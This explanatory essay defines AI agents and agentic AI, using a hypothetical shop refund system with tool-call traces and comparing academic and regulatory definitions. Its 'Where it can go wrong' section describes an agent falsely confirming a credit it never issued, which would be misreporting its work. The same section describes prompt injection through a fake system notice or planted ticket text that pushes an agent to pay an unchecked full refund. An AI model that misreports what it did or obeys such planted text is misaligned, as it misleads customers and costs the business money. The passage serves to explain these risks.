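# Defining AI agents and agentic AI, and whether they need trust, oversight and governance built in

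## What an AI agent is made of and how it works

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that chooses and takes actions through software tools, over several steps, toward a goal someone has set. Agentic AI refers to systems made of one or more such agents. Today's agents mostly rely on a large language model, the type of AI model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A chatbot produces text for a person to read, while some of an agent's output goes to other software, which then edits a file, books an appointment or sends a payment.

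Those are working definitions, and no definition is universally accepted yet. The wording matters because it determines which systems a rule covers. *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), an article for the lab of CNIL, the French data protection authority, compares the definitions that European institutions use. Some are broad enough to include older machines with no language model, such as a robotic vacuum cleaner that steers by its sensors. Others explicitly mention language models.

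Buyers, too, can't tell from the word "agent" alone whether a product will ask before it acts, or whether it will act at all. *Shelly Palmer's 4 questions sort real AI agents from rebranded chatbots* (Rijo, 2026) contrasts two definitions that marketers meet, in which the software company Klaviyo includes human sign-off while Amazon's guide leaves it out. Gartner (2026), a research firm that advises corporate buyers, warned in May 2026 of "agent washing", the practice of selling chatbots and assistants as agents. A year earlier, the firm had estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of agentic AI vendors were real, according to Cyprus Mail's *Over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects will be scrapped* (2025).

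Some laws apply whether or not a piece of software is called an agent. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), from Britain's consumer regulator, the CMA, lists processing refunds among the uses of agents and treats a business as responsible for what an agent does, just as it would be for an employee's conduct. A British customer with a faulty kettle is owed the same money whatever the shop calls its software. The definition matters where a rule or contract applies specifically to agents.

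### One refund system in four versions

Suppose an online shop wants to automate its refunds. Suppliers could offer it four quite different products.

Version A is a chatbot that only explains the refund policy, so a customer who wants money back still has to fill in a form. Even this chatbot may be called an agent, since Darous points out that people use "conversational agent" for the simplest chatbots as well as for systems that can act.

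Version B is a workflow. A language model sorts each request into a category, such as "damaged on arrival" or "changed their mind". Ordinary code then looks up the price, applies the rule for that category and pays. The model does one step, and programmers fixed the order of the rest in advance.

Version C is a single agent. The model has tools for looking up orders, reading the policy and paying, and it decides which to use, in what order, and how much to refund.

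Version D is a team of agents. A coordinating agent receives the request and passes parts of it to specialised agents, one each for orders, policy and payments. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, calls this the supervisor pattern. Agents can also work in sequence, where each agent's output is the next one's input, or as a "swarm", where they work at the same time and hand tasks to one another.

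Systems like version C already serve real customers. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes the customer-service agents of Keeta, the food-delivery business of the Chinese company Meituan. These agents work in seven regions and can issue refunds and compensation or hand a case to a person.

The same language model could sit inside all four versions. What separates them is the software around it.

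### The parts

IMDA breaks an agent into a model, instructions, memory, planning, tools and protocols. (Its list also has access limits, approvals and logs, which belong to governance.)

The model takes in text and produces text one small piece, or token, at a time. Its only view of the shop is the text that the surrounding program sends it. The input and output together cannot exceed a maximum length, called the context window.

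The deployer writes the agent's standing instructions, which set out its role, the returns policy and the procedure to follow. Jiang and colleagues explain that at Keeta, the model receives the business rules this way rather than through training. Managers can therefore revise the refund policy while the agent is running, and the model has to follow the new version from the text alone. This makes the agent's conduct depend on how the model interprets that text.

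Memory is stored information, from earlier in the same conversation or from past ones, that the program can add to the model's input. This information can mislead the model. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a collection of tests on this problem, describes how an agent with memories of full refunds for lost parcels also gives full refunds to customers who signed for their goods, despite the returns policy.

These systems plan mostly by generating text, rather than through a separate component. Developers train the model to write out the steps a task needs, and the plan then becomes part of the model's input.

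Tools let an agent act. Each tool is ordinary software with a name, a description and a list of the inputs it accepts. The model receives the description but not the code. To use a tool, the model produces a structured request called a tool call, which contains an identifier, the tool's name and its inputs, according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*. The model "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, so a separate program carries out the request.

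This explains a failure peculiar to agents, in which what the agent writes doesn't match what it has done. In one task from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a user asks the agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer, but none of the agent's tools can issue a credit. The model can still write a message falsely confirming one.

Protocols are shared formats for these exchanges, so developers don't have to write a new connection for every pair of systems. The Model Context Protocol links agents to tools, and might connect the shop's agent to a courier's tracking service. The Agent2Agent Protocol links agents to each other.

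### The loop

The parts work together in a short cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the same cycle would work for an agent running a refund desk.

1. The program receives a goal from the user and assembles a prompt: the instructions, the descriptions of the tools, and the request.
2. The model responds to the prompt with either a tool call or a message to the user.
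3. If the response is a tool call, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the end of the prompt.
4. The program sends the longer prompt back to the model, which chooses again in the light of the result.
5. When the model produces a message and no tool call, the cycle stops. The message may be an answer, or a question that the user has to settle before work can continue.

The model may also stop because it hits a length limit or refuses, and Anthropic leaves the surrounding application to handle those cases. On a long job, an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it replies, and since every result stays in the prompt, they could fill the context window. Codex deals with this by replacing the accumulated history with a shorter version once it passes a set length.

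Version B, the workflow, has no such cycle. Its model sorts the request once, and the workflow never sends the result of the price lookup back to the model for another decision. In version C, the single agent, every result can change what happens next.

### A refund, call by call

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk that is close to version C, and its tools will serve here. A customer writes that the kettle in order 4417 arrived cracked and asks for the money back. The model requests these calls one at a time, and each result arrives before it chooses the next:

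1. `get_customer(email="maya@example.com")` returns a customer record that matches the sender.
2. `lookup_order(order_id="4417")` returns two items, a kettle at £40 and a set of mugs at £25. The total is £65, and the parcel arrived six days ago.
3. `get_policy(item="kettle")` returns the shop's rules. A customer who reports damage within 30 days gets the full price of the item. A customer who has changed their mind gets the price less 10%.
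4. `check_eligibility(order_id="4417", item="kettle", reason="damaged")` returns "eligible", with an amount of £40.
5. `issue_refund(order_id="4417", item="kettle", amount=40.00)` returns "processing".
6. `lookup_order(order_id="4417")`, a second time, now shows a completed refund of £40.

The model then writes to the customer that £40 is on its way back to her card, and the cycle stops. If the order had contained two kettles, the model might have stopped after the second call to ask which one was cracked. If the fourth call had returned "not eligible", the model could have used another of Mohammadi's tools, `escalate`, to pass the case on.

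The sixth call is useful because a refund that is "processing" can still fail. A returns task in *AGIBenchmark* (2026) depends on such a check. The first refund comes back as "processing", and the agent can find out whether it went through only by checking the refund list or looking at the order again.

The shop's instructions may recommend this sequence, but no code enforces it. Mohammadi deliberately built `issue_refund` to pay out even if nobody has checked the order's eligibility, "exactly as a real payments API would" (an API is the interface through which one program sends requests to another).

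### Where it can go wrong

A mistake in the first two calls can lead to the wrong refund even if every later step is correct. The customer may share a name with someone else; the Era benchmark, which supplied the goodwill-credit task, also has a task with two look-alike accounts. The data may also be incomplete. In a scenario from *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), an order lookup gives a total of five orders but returns only three, and the agent has to report the gap without inventing the missing two. The agent can also misread the request. When Jiang and colleagues screened past conversations from Keeta's support system, they looked for defects such as applying the procedure for a missing item to a customer whose whole order had never arrived.

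The agent can next get the refund amount wrong. In the kettle case, the most likely mistake is refunding £65, the order total, instead of £40. A skipped eligibility check is harder to notice, because the model may still arrive at £40 and send the customer the same message. The agent can also send the money to the wrong place. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) groups this error with wrong amounts in one category of agent failure.

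Sometimes there is no single right answer. Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026), in *DRIP-R*, built return requests around ambiguities in Amazon's published returns policy, which accepts goods in "unused condition" without defining what counts as unused. They gave 400 scenarios to four models, and all four reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of them. Individual models were also inconsistent. On a smaller sample, agreement between repeated runs ranged from 28.6% to 69.5%, depending on the model. Newer models might do better, but only up to a point, because human annotators who saw only the tasks and the policy also disagreed about them. A shop that installs version C gives the model a good deal of discretion, possibly without realizing that its policy leaves room for it.

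There is little evidence on how often such errors happen, and the rate depends heavily on the model. Mohammadi let a small open model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, run the simulated desk 60 times. Automatic checks flagged 13 runs, none of which involved a wrong amount. In all 13, the model stopped too early, usually on orders that the shop had already refunded and that the procedure required it to escalate. The checks could not detect a wrongly chosen tool or an invented promise, so 13 is a minimum. In Keeta's own evaluation, 4.60% of conversations had a confirmed failure of any kind with GPT-5.4, the OpenAI model the company had been using, compared with 1.97% with the smaller model it trained as a replacement. For a business with a million conversations a month, 1.97% would be almost 20,000 failed conversations.

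These are all accidental errors, whereas prompt injection is an attack in which someone places instructions in text the agent will read, so that the model follows them as if they came from the deployer. Suppose the customer adds a line below the complaint, styled as a system notice, stating that a supervisor has approved a full refund and that no eligibility check is necessary. The model receives the shop's instructions, the policy and the customer's message as text in one prompt. Developers mark where each piece came from. In OpenAI's interface, as Bolin describes it, every item has a role that indicates how much weight it should have. But the model has to apply that weight correctly each time, and a convincing notice may lead it to give the customer's text too much.

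The text can sit in a web page, a delivery note or an old support ticket that a tool fetches partway through the job, so it needn't come from the person making the request. It needn't look like a command either. One ticket in the Era benchmark resembles a mild form of the attack. In it, a customer's comment claims that a member of staff already agreed to a full refund and a discount, and the agent's task is only to summarise the ticket for a colleague. If the agent repeats the claim as fact, its summary will seem to confirm what the customer said.

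The damage depends on which version of the refund system processes the line. Version A, the chatbot, might misstate the policy. In version B, the workflow, the line could cause a change-of-mind return to be classed as "damaged". The code would then pay £40 instead of the £36 due, but no wording could make it pay for the mugs. Version C can send the whole £65.

In version D, the team, the order agent might read the planted line and report to the coordinating agent that the customer is due a full refund. The payment agent would then receive an ordinary request from another agent, without the suspicious wording. Teams can also fail without an attacker. IMDA gives the example of a support agent that offers refunds to close complaints quickly while a revenue-protection agent blocks any refund above a threshold. Each agent is pursuing the goal it was given, but the customer is promised a refund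 that is then blocked.

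## What counts as an agent: the older definitions

Computer scientists and philosophers were arguing over the word "agent" long before language models could call tools. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, repeat the computer scientist Carl Hewitt's remark that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses people who build agents just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses the rest of AI. They thought the disagreement might do no harm while people were building useful things, but worried that "agent" could become a "noise" term.

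The definitions are easiest to compare when applied to the same four examples. A thermostat reads a room's temperature and switches a heater on or off. A payroll program runs once a month, reads hours and rates, calculates everyone's pay, and stops. A chess program picks moves against an opponent. The fourth example is version C of the refund system, the single language-model agent that chooses its own tool calls.

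### Sensing and acting

The broadest definition is in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. In its chapter *Intelligent Agents*, the word covers anything that one could regard as taking in its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through actuators, such as a motor or, for software, a network message. A function describes how the agent behaves:

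f : P* → A

Here P* is the set of possible histories of what the agent has perceived, and A is the set of actions it can take. For a simple thermostat, only the latest reading matters, so a history ending in 18° leads to "heater on". For version C, the history is the customer's message plus every tool result so far, and the action is the next tool call.

A thermostat clearly qualifies as an agent, and Roli's *Intelligent agents*, a set of slides adapted from the textbook, lists thermostats alongside humans and robots. The payroll program qualifies too. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, pointed out that if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting, "every program is an agent". Russell and Norvig acknowledge that one could view even a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4", but say this would hardly help anyone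 understand a calculator. They intend the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems", not as a way to divide the world into agents and everything else.

Franklin and Graesser did want a line dividing agents from other programs. They define an autonomous agent as a system within an environment that senses and acts on that environment over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda", and whose actions affect what it will sense later. A payroll program doesn't qualify because its payslips don't normally change the hours it reads next month, and because it doesn't keep acting over time but "runs once and then goes into a coma". A spell checker run on a finished document fails for the same reasons, though one that corrected mistakes as a person typed might pass.

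A thermostat meets the definition because it heats the room, then senses the higher temperature and switches the heater off. Franklin and Graesser noticed this and kept their definition anyway, writing: "Espousing a definition entails these risks". Version C also meets it. In the kettle example, its fifth call issued a refund, and its sixth looked up the order and found that refund. The shop chose Version C's goal, but Franklin and Graesser count goals that another agent has designed in. A chess program meets the definition during a game, since each move changes the position it will face next. A chess program that analyses a single position and quits is closer to the payroll program, because its output doesn't affect what it senses later.

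### Describing a machine by its beliefs and goals

Wooldridge and Jennings separated a weak notion of agency from a stronger one. The weak notion has four properties. An agent operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions (autonomy). It communicates with other agents and perhaps with people (social ability), responds in good time to changes around it (reactivity), and takes the initiative in pursuing goals (pro-activeness). A thermostat reacts, but it doesn't take initiative or communicate with other agents. Version C has most of these properties, although it does nothing until a customer writes in. Wooldridge and Jennings had more initiative in mind. In one of their scenarios, an assistant sees that a conference has accepted its user's paper and starts looking into travel without being asked.

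Under the stronger notion, people also design or describe the system using concepts they normally reserve for humans, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. Wooldridge and Jennings drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett to defend this way of talking about machines.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. The physical stance starts from what it is made of and the laws of physics. The design stance starts from what it is supposed to do, so anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predicts it will do whatever serves those wants. Dennett calls anything whose behaviour can be reliably predicted this way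 an "intentional system", and holds that being one is all it takes to be a real believer.

We can predict that a chess computer won't take your knight by assuming it believes the capture would eventually lose it a rook and wants to avoid that. For the payroll program, we can already predict everything from the design stance, so attributing beliefs adds nothing. The thermostat barely qualifies as having beliefs. An engineer can describe it as believing that the room is cold but doesn't need to, and Dennett calls it about as "degenerate" a case as could hold anyone's attention.

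Dennett himself raises the objection that the intentional stance can be applied to anything. His example is a lectern, which one could describe as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. Describing it this way adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put. Wooldridge and Jennings make a similar point about a light switch and arrive at a stricter test, under which an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description requires the intentional stance.

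A harder objection is that what counts as simplest may depend on the observer. If Martians could predict every human movement by tracking particles, humans might be agents only to observers with weaker physics. Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing a real pattern. People can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different finger movements and vocal sounds, all with much the same effect on the market, and only a description in terms of beliefs and desires groups them together. Whether the stance works is an objective matter, even though observers can choose whether to adopt it.

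The intentional stance works fairly well on version C. "It wants to settle the complaint and believes the kettle is eligible" predicts the refund call, and that prediction would be harder to get from the model's internal numbers. Predictions are less precise where the policy is ambiguous. In the tests by Borkakoty and colleagues, repeated runs of the same model often reached different outcomes. Dennett accepts a similar limit in chess, where the stance often narrows many legal moves to a handful but not to one.

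### Agents that generate their own norms

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, complained that most definitions lean on words such as "sensing", "action" and "goal" without explaining them. They set three conditions:

- Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings, so that no observer has to draw the boundary.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system actively changes the terms of its interaction with the environment, at least some of the time.
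- Normativity: it does so according to a norm that comes from the system itself.

A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions. It builds and repairs its own membrane, it drives its own movement, and it will break down if it doesn't find what it needs. The tremor of a person with Parkinson's disease fails on normativity, because the movement comes from the person but follows no goal. A kitten being warmed by its mother also fails, because the warmth benefits the kitten by its own norms but the mother provides it.

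A thermostat doesn't produce or maintain itself, and somebody else chose its 20° target. The payroll program, the chess program and version C fail in the same way. Barandiaran and colleagues explicitly exclude systems that only satisfy norms "imposed from outside", such as those that optimise an externally fixed function. The shop might withdraw version C after too many bad refunds, but nothing in its design makes it regulate its refunds to stay in operation.

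The conditions don't require an agent to be alive. A self-sustaining network of habits or patterns of behaviour could meet them in principle, so artificial agents remain possible. Adding more tools to version C wouldn't make it an agent.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. A firm would probably change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, whereas a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe wouldn't adapt to a wider one. Kenton and colleagues wanted a test that researchers could run as an experiment, because mistakes about which parts of a system are agents can spoil an analysis of its safety.

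Their main example is a mouse on ice that can go left or right. With probability p = 0.75 it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

and if it chooses left the chance is 0.30. Now the experimenter moves the cheese, so that q = 0.1, and lets the mouse learn about this over repeated trials. The two chances swap, and a mouse that wants cheese starts going left. That change in its rule is the evidence of agency. Changing the ice so that the mouse usually slips would have the same effect.

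Suppose the thermostat's rule is "heater on below 20°, off above". The experimenter rewires the heater so that "on" cools the room, then checks which signal the thermostat sends at each temperature. At 18° it sends "on". The room cools to 17°, and the thermostat sends "on" again. The room now behaves differently, but the rule hasn't changed, so the thermostat is not an agent.

Next, the experimenter makes the same change before anyone has built the thermostat, and tells its designers about it. They would presumably build one that sends "on" above 20° and "off" below. This time the rule has changed, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent.

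The verdicts differ because a rule can adapt only to changes made before the rule is final, and a thermostat's rule is final once the designers finish their work. An experimenter who counts only the box on the wall as the system therefore makes changes too late for the rule to adapt, while one who includes the designers can make them early enough.

The method can also identify the goal. If the thermostat's signal did not reach a heater, the designers would have no reason to prefer one rule to another, which shows that they were choosing the rule for its effects. If the occupants' comfort no longer depended on temperature, the designers would stop caring what the heater did, which shows that temperature is a means to the goal of comfort.

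Kenton and colleagues also apply the test to reinforcement learning, which trains a program through rewards. In most cases, the finished policy fails because it is frozen, while the training process that produced it passes. They regard this as an insight, since simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. But if the bank started reading payroll amounts as pence instead of pounds, the programmers would rewrite the payroll program, so that program also passes if they count as part of the system. Almost any tool that somebody maintains would pass for the same reason, so the test may only be detecting the people who maintain it.

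Version C is harder to classify, and *Discovering Agents* has no language-model example to settle the question. The model in version C usually stays fixed after training, like any other trained policy. But if the shop edits the refund tool's description to state that amounts are now in pence, the model will probably request 4000 instead of 40.00, with no retraining. Kenton and colleagues classify humans as agents because people usually adapt when someone tells them about such a change, and they note that plain language is an easy way to tell them. By that standard, version C qualifies as an agent without relying on its designers to adapt it, unlike the thermostat. A sceptic could reply that version C's policy never changed, because the same fixed function received different text.

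### Whether the answer depends on the observer

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that disputes of this kind have no answer until someone chooses a frame of reference. They adapt the conditions in *Defining Agency* into four, each of which requires a prior choice: having a boundary, being the source of one's own actions, having a goal, and adapting behaviour in pursuit of that goal.

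When a person uses a stick, the system can be defined to include the stick or leave it out. Whether something is the source of its actions depends on which causes the observer includes in the model, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. Goals are too easy to find, since even a broken thermostat that always gives the same output fits the goal of giving that output. A fixed rule from inputs to actions is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if the rule itself has to change. The disagreement over version C and the pence is about which of these two meanings of adaptation to use.

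Abel and colleagues argue philosophically, without a formal proof, and leave open how to choose a good frame. Barandiaran and colleagues would resist the claim about boundaries. They argue that a cell marks its own boundary, and that if every agent needed an observer to draw one, that observer would need another, and so on. They also require the norm to come from the system itself. Abel and colleagues require only that the system have some goal or norm, which is a much easier condition for a thermostat to meet. On asymmetry, however, Barandiaran and colleagues concede that what counts as an agent modulating its interaction "is often a matter of choice for the modeler".

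Some answers are better than others even though they depend on the frame. Once people agree where the thermostat ends and what sort of change counts, the heater experiment has a definite result. A regulator or buyer who uses the word "agent" has to make those choices too, and is better off writing them down.

### The verdicts side by side

The sources themselves give the verdicts marked †. The others come from applying each definition to the example.

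| Definition | Thermostat | Payroll program | Chess program | Refund version C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | Yes† | Yes, but not usefully | Yes | Yes |
| Wooldridge and Jennings, weak | No | No | Borderline | Mostly |
| Wooldridge and Jennings, strong | No | No | Borderline | Mostly, if people describe it by beliefs and goals |
| Franklin and Graesser | Yes† | No† | Yes, during a game | Yes |
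| Dennett | Barely† | No | Yes† | Yes |
| Barandiaran and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| Kenton and colleagues | Only with its designers† | Only with its programmers | Only with its programmers or training | Arguably, if the prompt describes the change |
| Abel and colleagues | Depends on the frame† | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame |

The chess entries are for an ordinary program with the rules of chess written into its code. It pursues a goal, but it acts only on its turn and communicates only in moves, so it is "borderline" on the weak notion. If bishops began to move like rooks, it would keep planning for normal bishops until someone updated it.

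### Two senses of "agent"

Franklin and Graesser noticed that the definitions of their day drew on two everyday meanings of "agent", which can be something that acts or someone who acts for another with permission. A bacterium is an agent only in the first sense, while an estate agent is one in both and acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called the principal. Most of the definitions above use the first sense. IBM's definition, which Franklin and Graesser quote, uses the second, describing software that carries out operations "on behalf of a user or another program".

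Version C is supposed to be an agent in both senses, and its principal is the shop, even though it spends its time talking to customers. We can ask how capable anything that pursues goals is and what it is aiming at, but if it represents someone, we can also ask who gave it authority, how far that authority goes and who answers for its mistakes.

Arguments go wrong when they switch between the two senses of "agent". A refund agent that needs approval above £50 can still be an agent, though someone might argue that it isn't because agents are autonomous by definition. Human representatives work under such limits all the time, and even in the first sense, autonomy needn't mean an absence of limits. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) characterises an agent's autonomy by how a changing framework of factors restricts it. People can also make the opposite mistake and assume that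 software called an agent must be loyal to its user. Wooldridge and Jennings don't include "benevolence", the assumption that an agent will always try to do what is asked of it, in their weak notion of agency, but list it among the extra attributes that researchers sometimes discuss.

The second sense is also hard to reconcile with *Defining Agency*. A good representative follows its principal's norms, but Barandiaran and colleagues do not call a system an agent if it follows only norms from outside. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a formal theory, bases its vocabulary on delegated agency. It includes a set of permitted actions and an "action firewall" to keep the system within them.

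### Too many agents or too few

Broad definitions include thermostats because sensing, acting and having a target are easy conditions to meet. A rule that borrowed Russell and Norvig's wording would cover the shop's heating controls as well as its refund agent. Russell and Norvig defend their definition by saying that they were choosing a subject for a textbook, and that AI concentrates on systems with significant computing resources and difficult decisions to make. Franklin and Graesser concede that their own class of agents is probably "too large to be useful as is". They propose adding properties, such as learning or communication with people, to pick out the agents that matter for a given purpose.

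Dennett argues in defence that the thermostat differs from richer systems by degrees. As it gains eyes, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, its "beliefs" become more clearly about heat and this particular room. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, objected to the demand for a sharp line. He wrote in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) that concepts such as belief have meaning only in approximate theories, and that insisting on an answer for every conceivable case destroys those concepts. That position is reasonable for a scientist but less helpful to someone drafting a contract, who needs to know whether version B counts.

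Narrow definitions have the opposite problem. Under the conditions in *Defining Agency*, version C could send £65 to the wrong customer, and the only agents involved would be the people around it. Barandiaran and colleagues don't expect their definition to fit every legitimate use of the word. They wanted it to guide research into minds and living things, and they think a strict standard is useful because it shows how far artificial systems still have to go. That defence holds for their purpose but not for the shop's, because a wrong refund costs the same whether or not the software has norms of its own. Current institutional definitions mostly avoid the question by describing what a system does.

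## How AI agents and agentic AI are defined today

Nearly all current definitions of an AI agent require it to do more than produce text. Beyond that, some depend on the tools a system has, and others on who decides its next step or whether it contains a language model. The term "agentic AI" is even less settled, because some institutions use it for any system of this kind and others only for a team of agents. In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) compared eleven regulatory and industry frameworks and reported technical inaccuracies in every one.

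### Tools and actions

The shortest definition in use is that "agents are models using tools in a loop". Hannah Moran of Anthropic gave it in a workshop at the company's developer conference in May 2025, after the programmer Simon Willison (2025) had listened with frustration to speaker after speaker talking about agents without defining them. In the loop, which Bolin described in Codex, the result of each tool call goes back to the model, which then chooses what to do next. Willison's own wording adds that the loop serves a goal. By September, he thought "agent" might finally have a widely enough agreed meaning to be useful jargon.

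Five months later, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) still reported no agreed definition of an agent. It counts an AI system as an agent if the system has tools for taking actions, such as running code or messaging other agents. This definition doesn't require a goal, a loop or a minimum number of steps. Anthropic chose it for a study of how customers use its models. The company can see the requests that customers' software sends, but it can't reliably tell which requests belong to the same job, so it analysed single tool calls. Anthropic describes its definition as compatible with Willison's. Any system that runs tools in a loop meets Anthropic's definition, but a system that makes one call and stops doesn't meet Willison's.

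The definition in the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a Q&A page on the EU's AI law, is closer to the one in Russell and Norvig's textbook. The Commission says there is broad agreement that an agent takes in information from its environment, processes it, and acts on the result in ways that may affect that environment. It adds that no law defines the term, and that the AI Act covers agents through its existing definitions of AI systems and models.

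Thermostats meet the textbook definition because they sense and act, but the word "AI" excludes them here. Under the Act, an AI system must infer from its input how to produce its output, and an ordinary thermostat only follows a rule that somebody wrote.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) adds a condition about length. It describes an agent as performing sequences of actions across connected tools and data sources, with little human involvement in the steps between. That excludes the system that makes a single call. It doesn't settle who has to choose the sequence, the programmer or the model. (Australia's Digital Transformation Agency also writes permissions and oversight into its definition, which makes safeguards part of what an agent is.)

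### Who chooses the next step

In December 2024, Anthropic gave developers a stricter test in its guide *Building Effective Agents*. A system is a workflow if code written in advance controls how the models and tools are used, and an agent if the model directs its own process and picks its tools as it goes. Version B of the refund system is a workflow because the model only sorts each request and code does the rest. Version C, the single-agent version, counts as an agent because the model chooses its own tool calls.

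OpenAI made a similar distinction in its 2025 guide for developers. It did not count an application as an agent if the application used a language model but didn't let the model control the workflow. OpenAI also described agents as accomplishing tasks independently on the user's behalf, so its definition combined the two everyday senses of "agent", someone who acts and someone who acts for another person.

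The difference matters to the shop because a misleading message can do far more damage in version C than in version B. But real products often mix the two designs. If the shop's code forces an eligibility check before every payment but lets the model choose everything else, the system is mostly an agent. It is mostly a workflow if the code fixes every step except one, where the model may decide to ask for a photograph of the damage. No obvious point divides the two. AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from Spain's data protection authority, describes the same range, from a rigid coded plan to a conversation in which each decision depends on what came before.

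Anthropic's 2024 guide used "agentic systems" to cover both workflows and agents, so a workflow could be agentic without being an agent. Other institutions have since set stricter requirements for calling a system "agentic" than for calling it an "agent".

### One agent or several

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises on economic policy, published *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* in February 2026. In it, Luis Aranda and Kasumi Sugimoto identify the features that existing definitions cite most often. They then map these onto the OECD's definition of an AI system, which is a machine-based system that works towards some objective and infers from its input what output to produce.

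*OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, an article in the marketing trade publication PPC Land, reports on a review of 18 sources. All 18 mentioned objectives and outputs, and most mentioned autonomy. Many, but not all, mentioned influence on the environment and the ability to adapt. Only four mentioned data or input.

These counts are good evidence of which terms are uncontroversial, but weaker evidence of what makes something an agent, because objectives and outputs are already part of the definition of an AI system. A spam filter, for example, has both. The main features that distinguish an agent are outputs that are actions, the use of tools and some degree of autonomy.

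The resulting distinction appears in the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a summary of the paper:

- AI agents are systems that perceive their environment and act on it with a degree of autonomy. They use tools as needed to achieve specific goals, and they adapt as inputs and contexts change.
- Agentic AI "generally refers to systems composed of multiple co-ordinated AI agents". These can break tasks down, collaborate, and pursue complex objectives autonomously over extended periods. Their designers intend them for more open-ended and less predictable environments, physical or virtual, and for minimal human supervision.

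The word "generally" matters because Aranda and Sugimoto were describing how people use the term, not setting a standard. A disclaimer on the summary states that its opinions aren't necessarily the official views of the OECD or its members.

The paper also separates autonomy from agency. According to PPC Land, autonomy is the capacity to act without direct human involvement, while agency involves forming one's own goals, reasoning over the long term and adapting strategically. Version C has a fair amount of autonomy but little agency, because the shop gave it its goal. Since the definition of an AI agent requires only some autonomy, a system can be an AI agent with hardly any agency, even though the word "agent" suggests otherwise.

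The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, distinguishes the two terms more sharply in its *TechSonar Report 2025-2026* (2025). An AI agent is a single system that performs tasks and uses tools to achieve simple goals. Agentic AI coordinates several agents, manages their communication and distributes the work. The report gives the example of a medical system in which one agent analyses scans, another retrieves the patient's records, a third combines the two and suggests diagnoses, and a fourth runs the process.

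According to the EDPS, most practical applications in November 2025 were individual agents for specific tasks such as customer service, working in controlled environments under significant human oversight, and "for this reason" they were not agentic AI. The EDPS does not make clear which of those facts is the reason. If it is the oversight, that conflicts with an earlier passage, in which agentic AI ranges from systems that need some user input to completely independent ones. In the same chapter, the EDPS describes genuinely autonomous systems for managing complex business processes as a future development. That forecast was soon out of date, at least outside business process management, as Anthropic reported three months later that multi-agent systems were already operating autonomously for hours.

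Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee made a similar distinction earlier in 2025 in *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI*. They contrasted agents built for particular tasks with systems in which several agents collaborate, divide up the work and keep a persistent memory. Darous quotes another part of their definition, in which agentic AI gives agents the ability to "learn continuously". Few of today's products would meet this definition if learning meant retraining the model. The AEPD avoids this problem with a footnote explaining that an agent's "learning" doesn't involve retraining its language model. Instead, the stored information that the model receives changes.

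Darous concludes from a survey of French and European definitions that institutions generally seem to agree on a multi-agent meaning of agentic AI. Inria (2026), the French computer science institute, similarly finds orchestrated collaboration between agents in all the definitions it cites. But institutions agree less than these findings suggest. Darous includes the Spanish AEPD because its guide uses the phrase "one or more agents", but that phrase comes from a list of components that an agentic system could have, and it lets a single agent qualify. Some of the apparent agreement may also come from shared sources, since the EDPS recommends the paper by Sapkota and colleagues and Inria cites it.

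### Whether a language model is essential

The AEPD includes the technology in its definition of an AI agent, which is an AI system that uses language models to meet a goal. Read alone, that definition would cover version A, the chatbot, which uses a language model to meet the goal of explaining the returns policy.

The guide also lists characteristics that agents have to varying degrees. They operate without constant human intervention, perceive their surroundings, take actions outside the conversation, plan, remember and show initiative. People have long hoped for such initiative. In a 1984 interview that Willison has added to a collection of definitions, Steve Jobs predicted that computers would become "agents" that anticipate what their users want. Version C does nothing until a customer writes in, so it would score low on initiative and reasonably well on the other characteristics.

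The AEPD distinguishes agents by how they use the language model. In an agent, the model breaks the task into parts and directs the work, while many other programs use one to translate or summarise text. This brings the Spanish definition close to the workflow test, even though its opening sentence is much broader.

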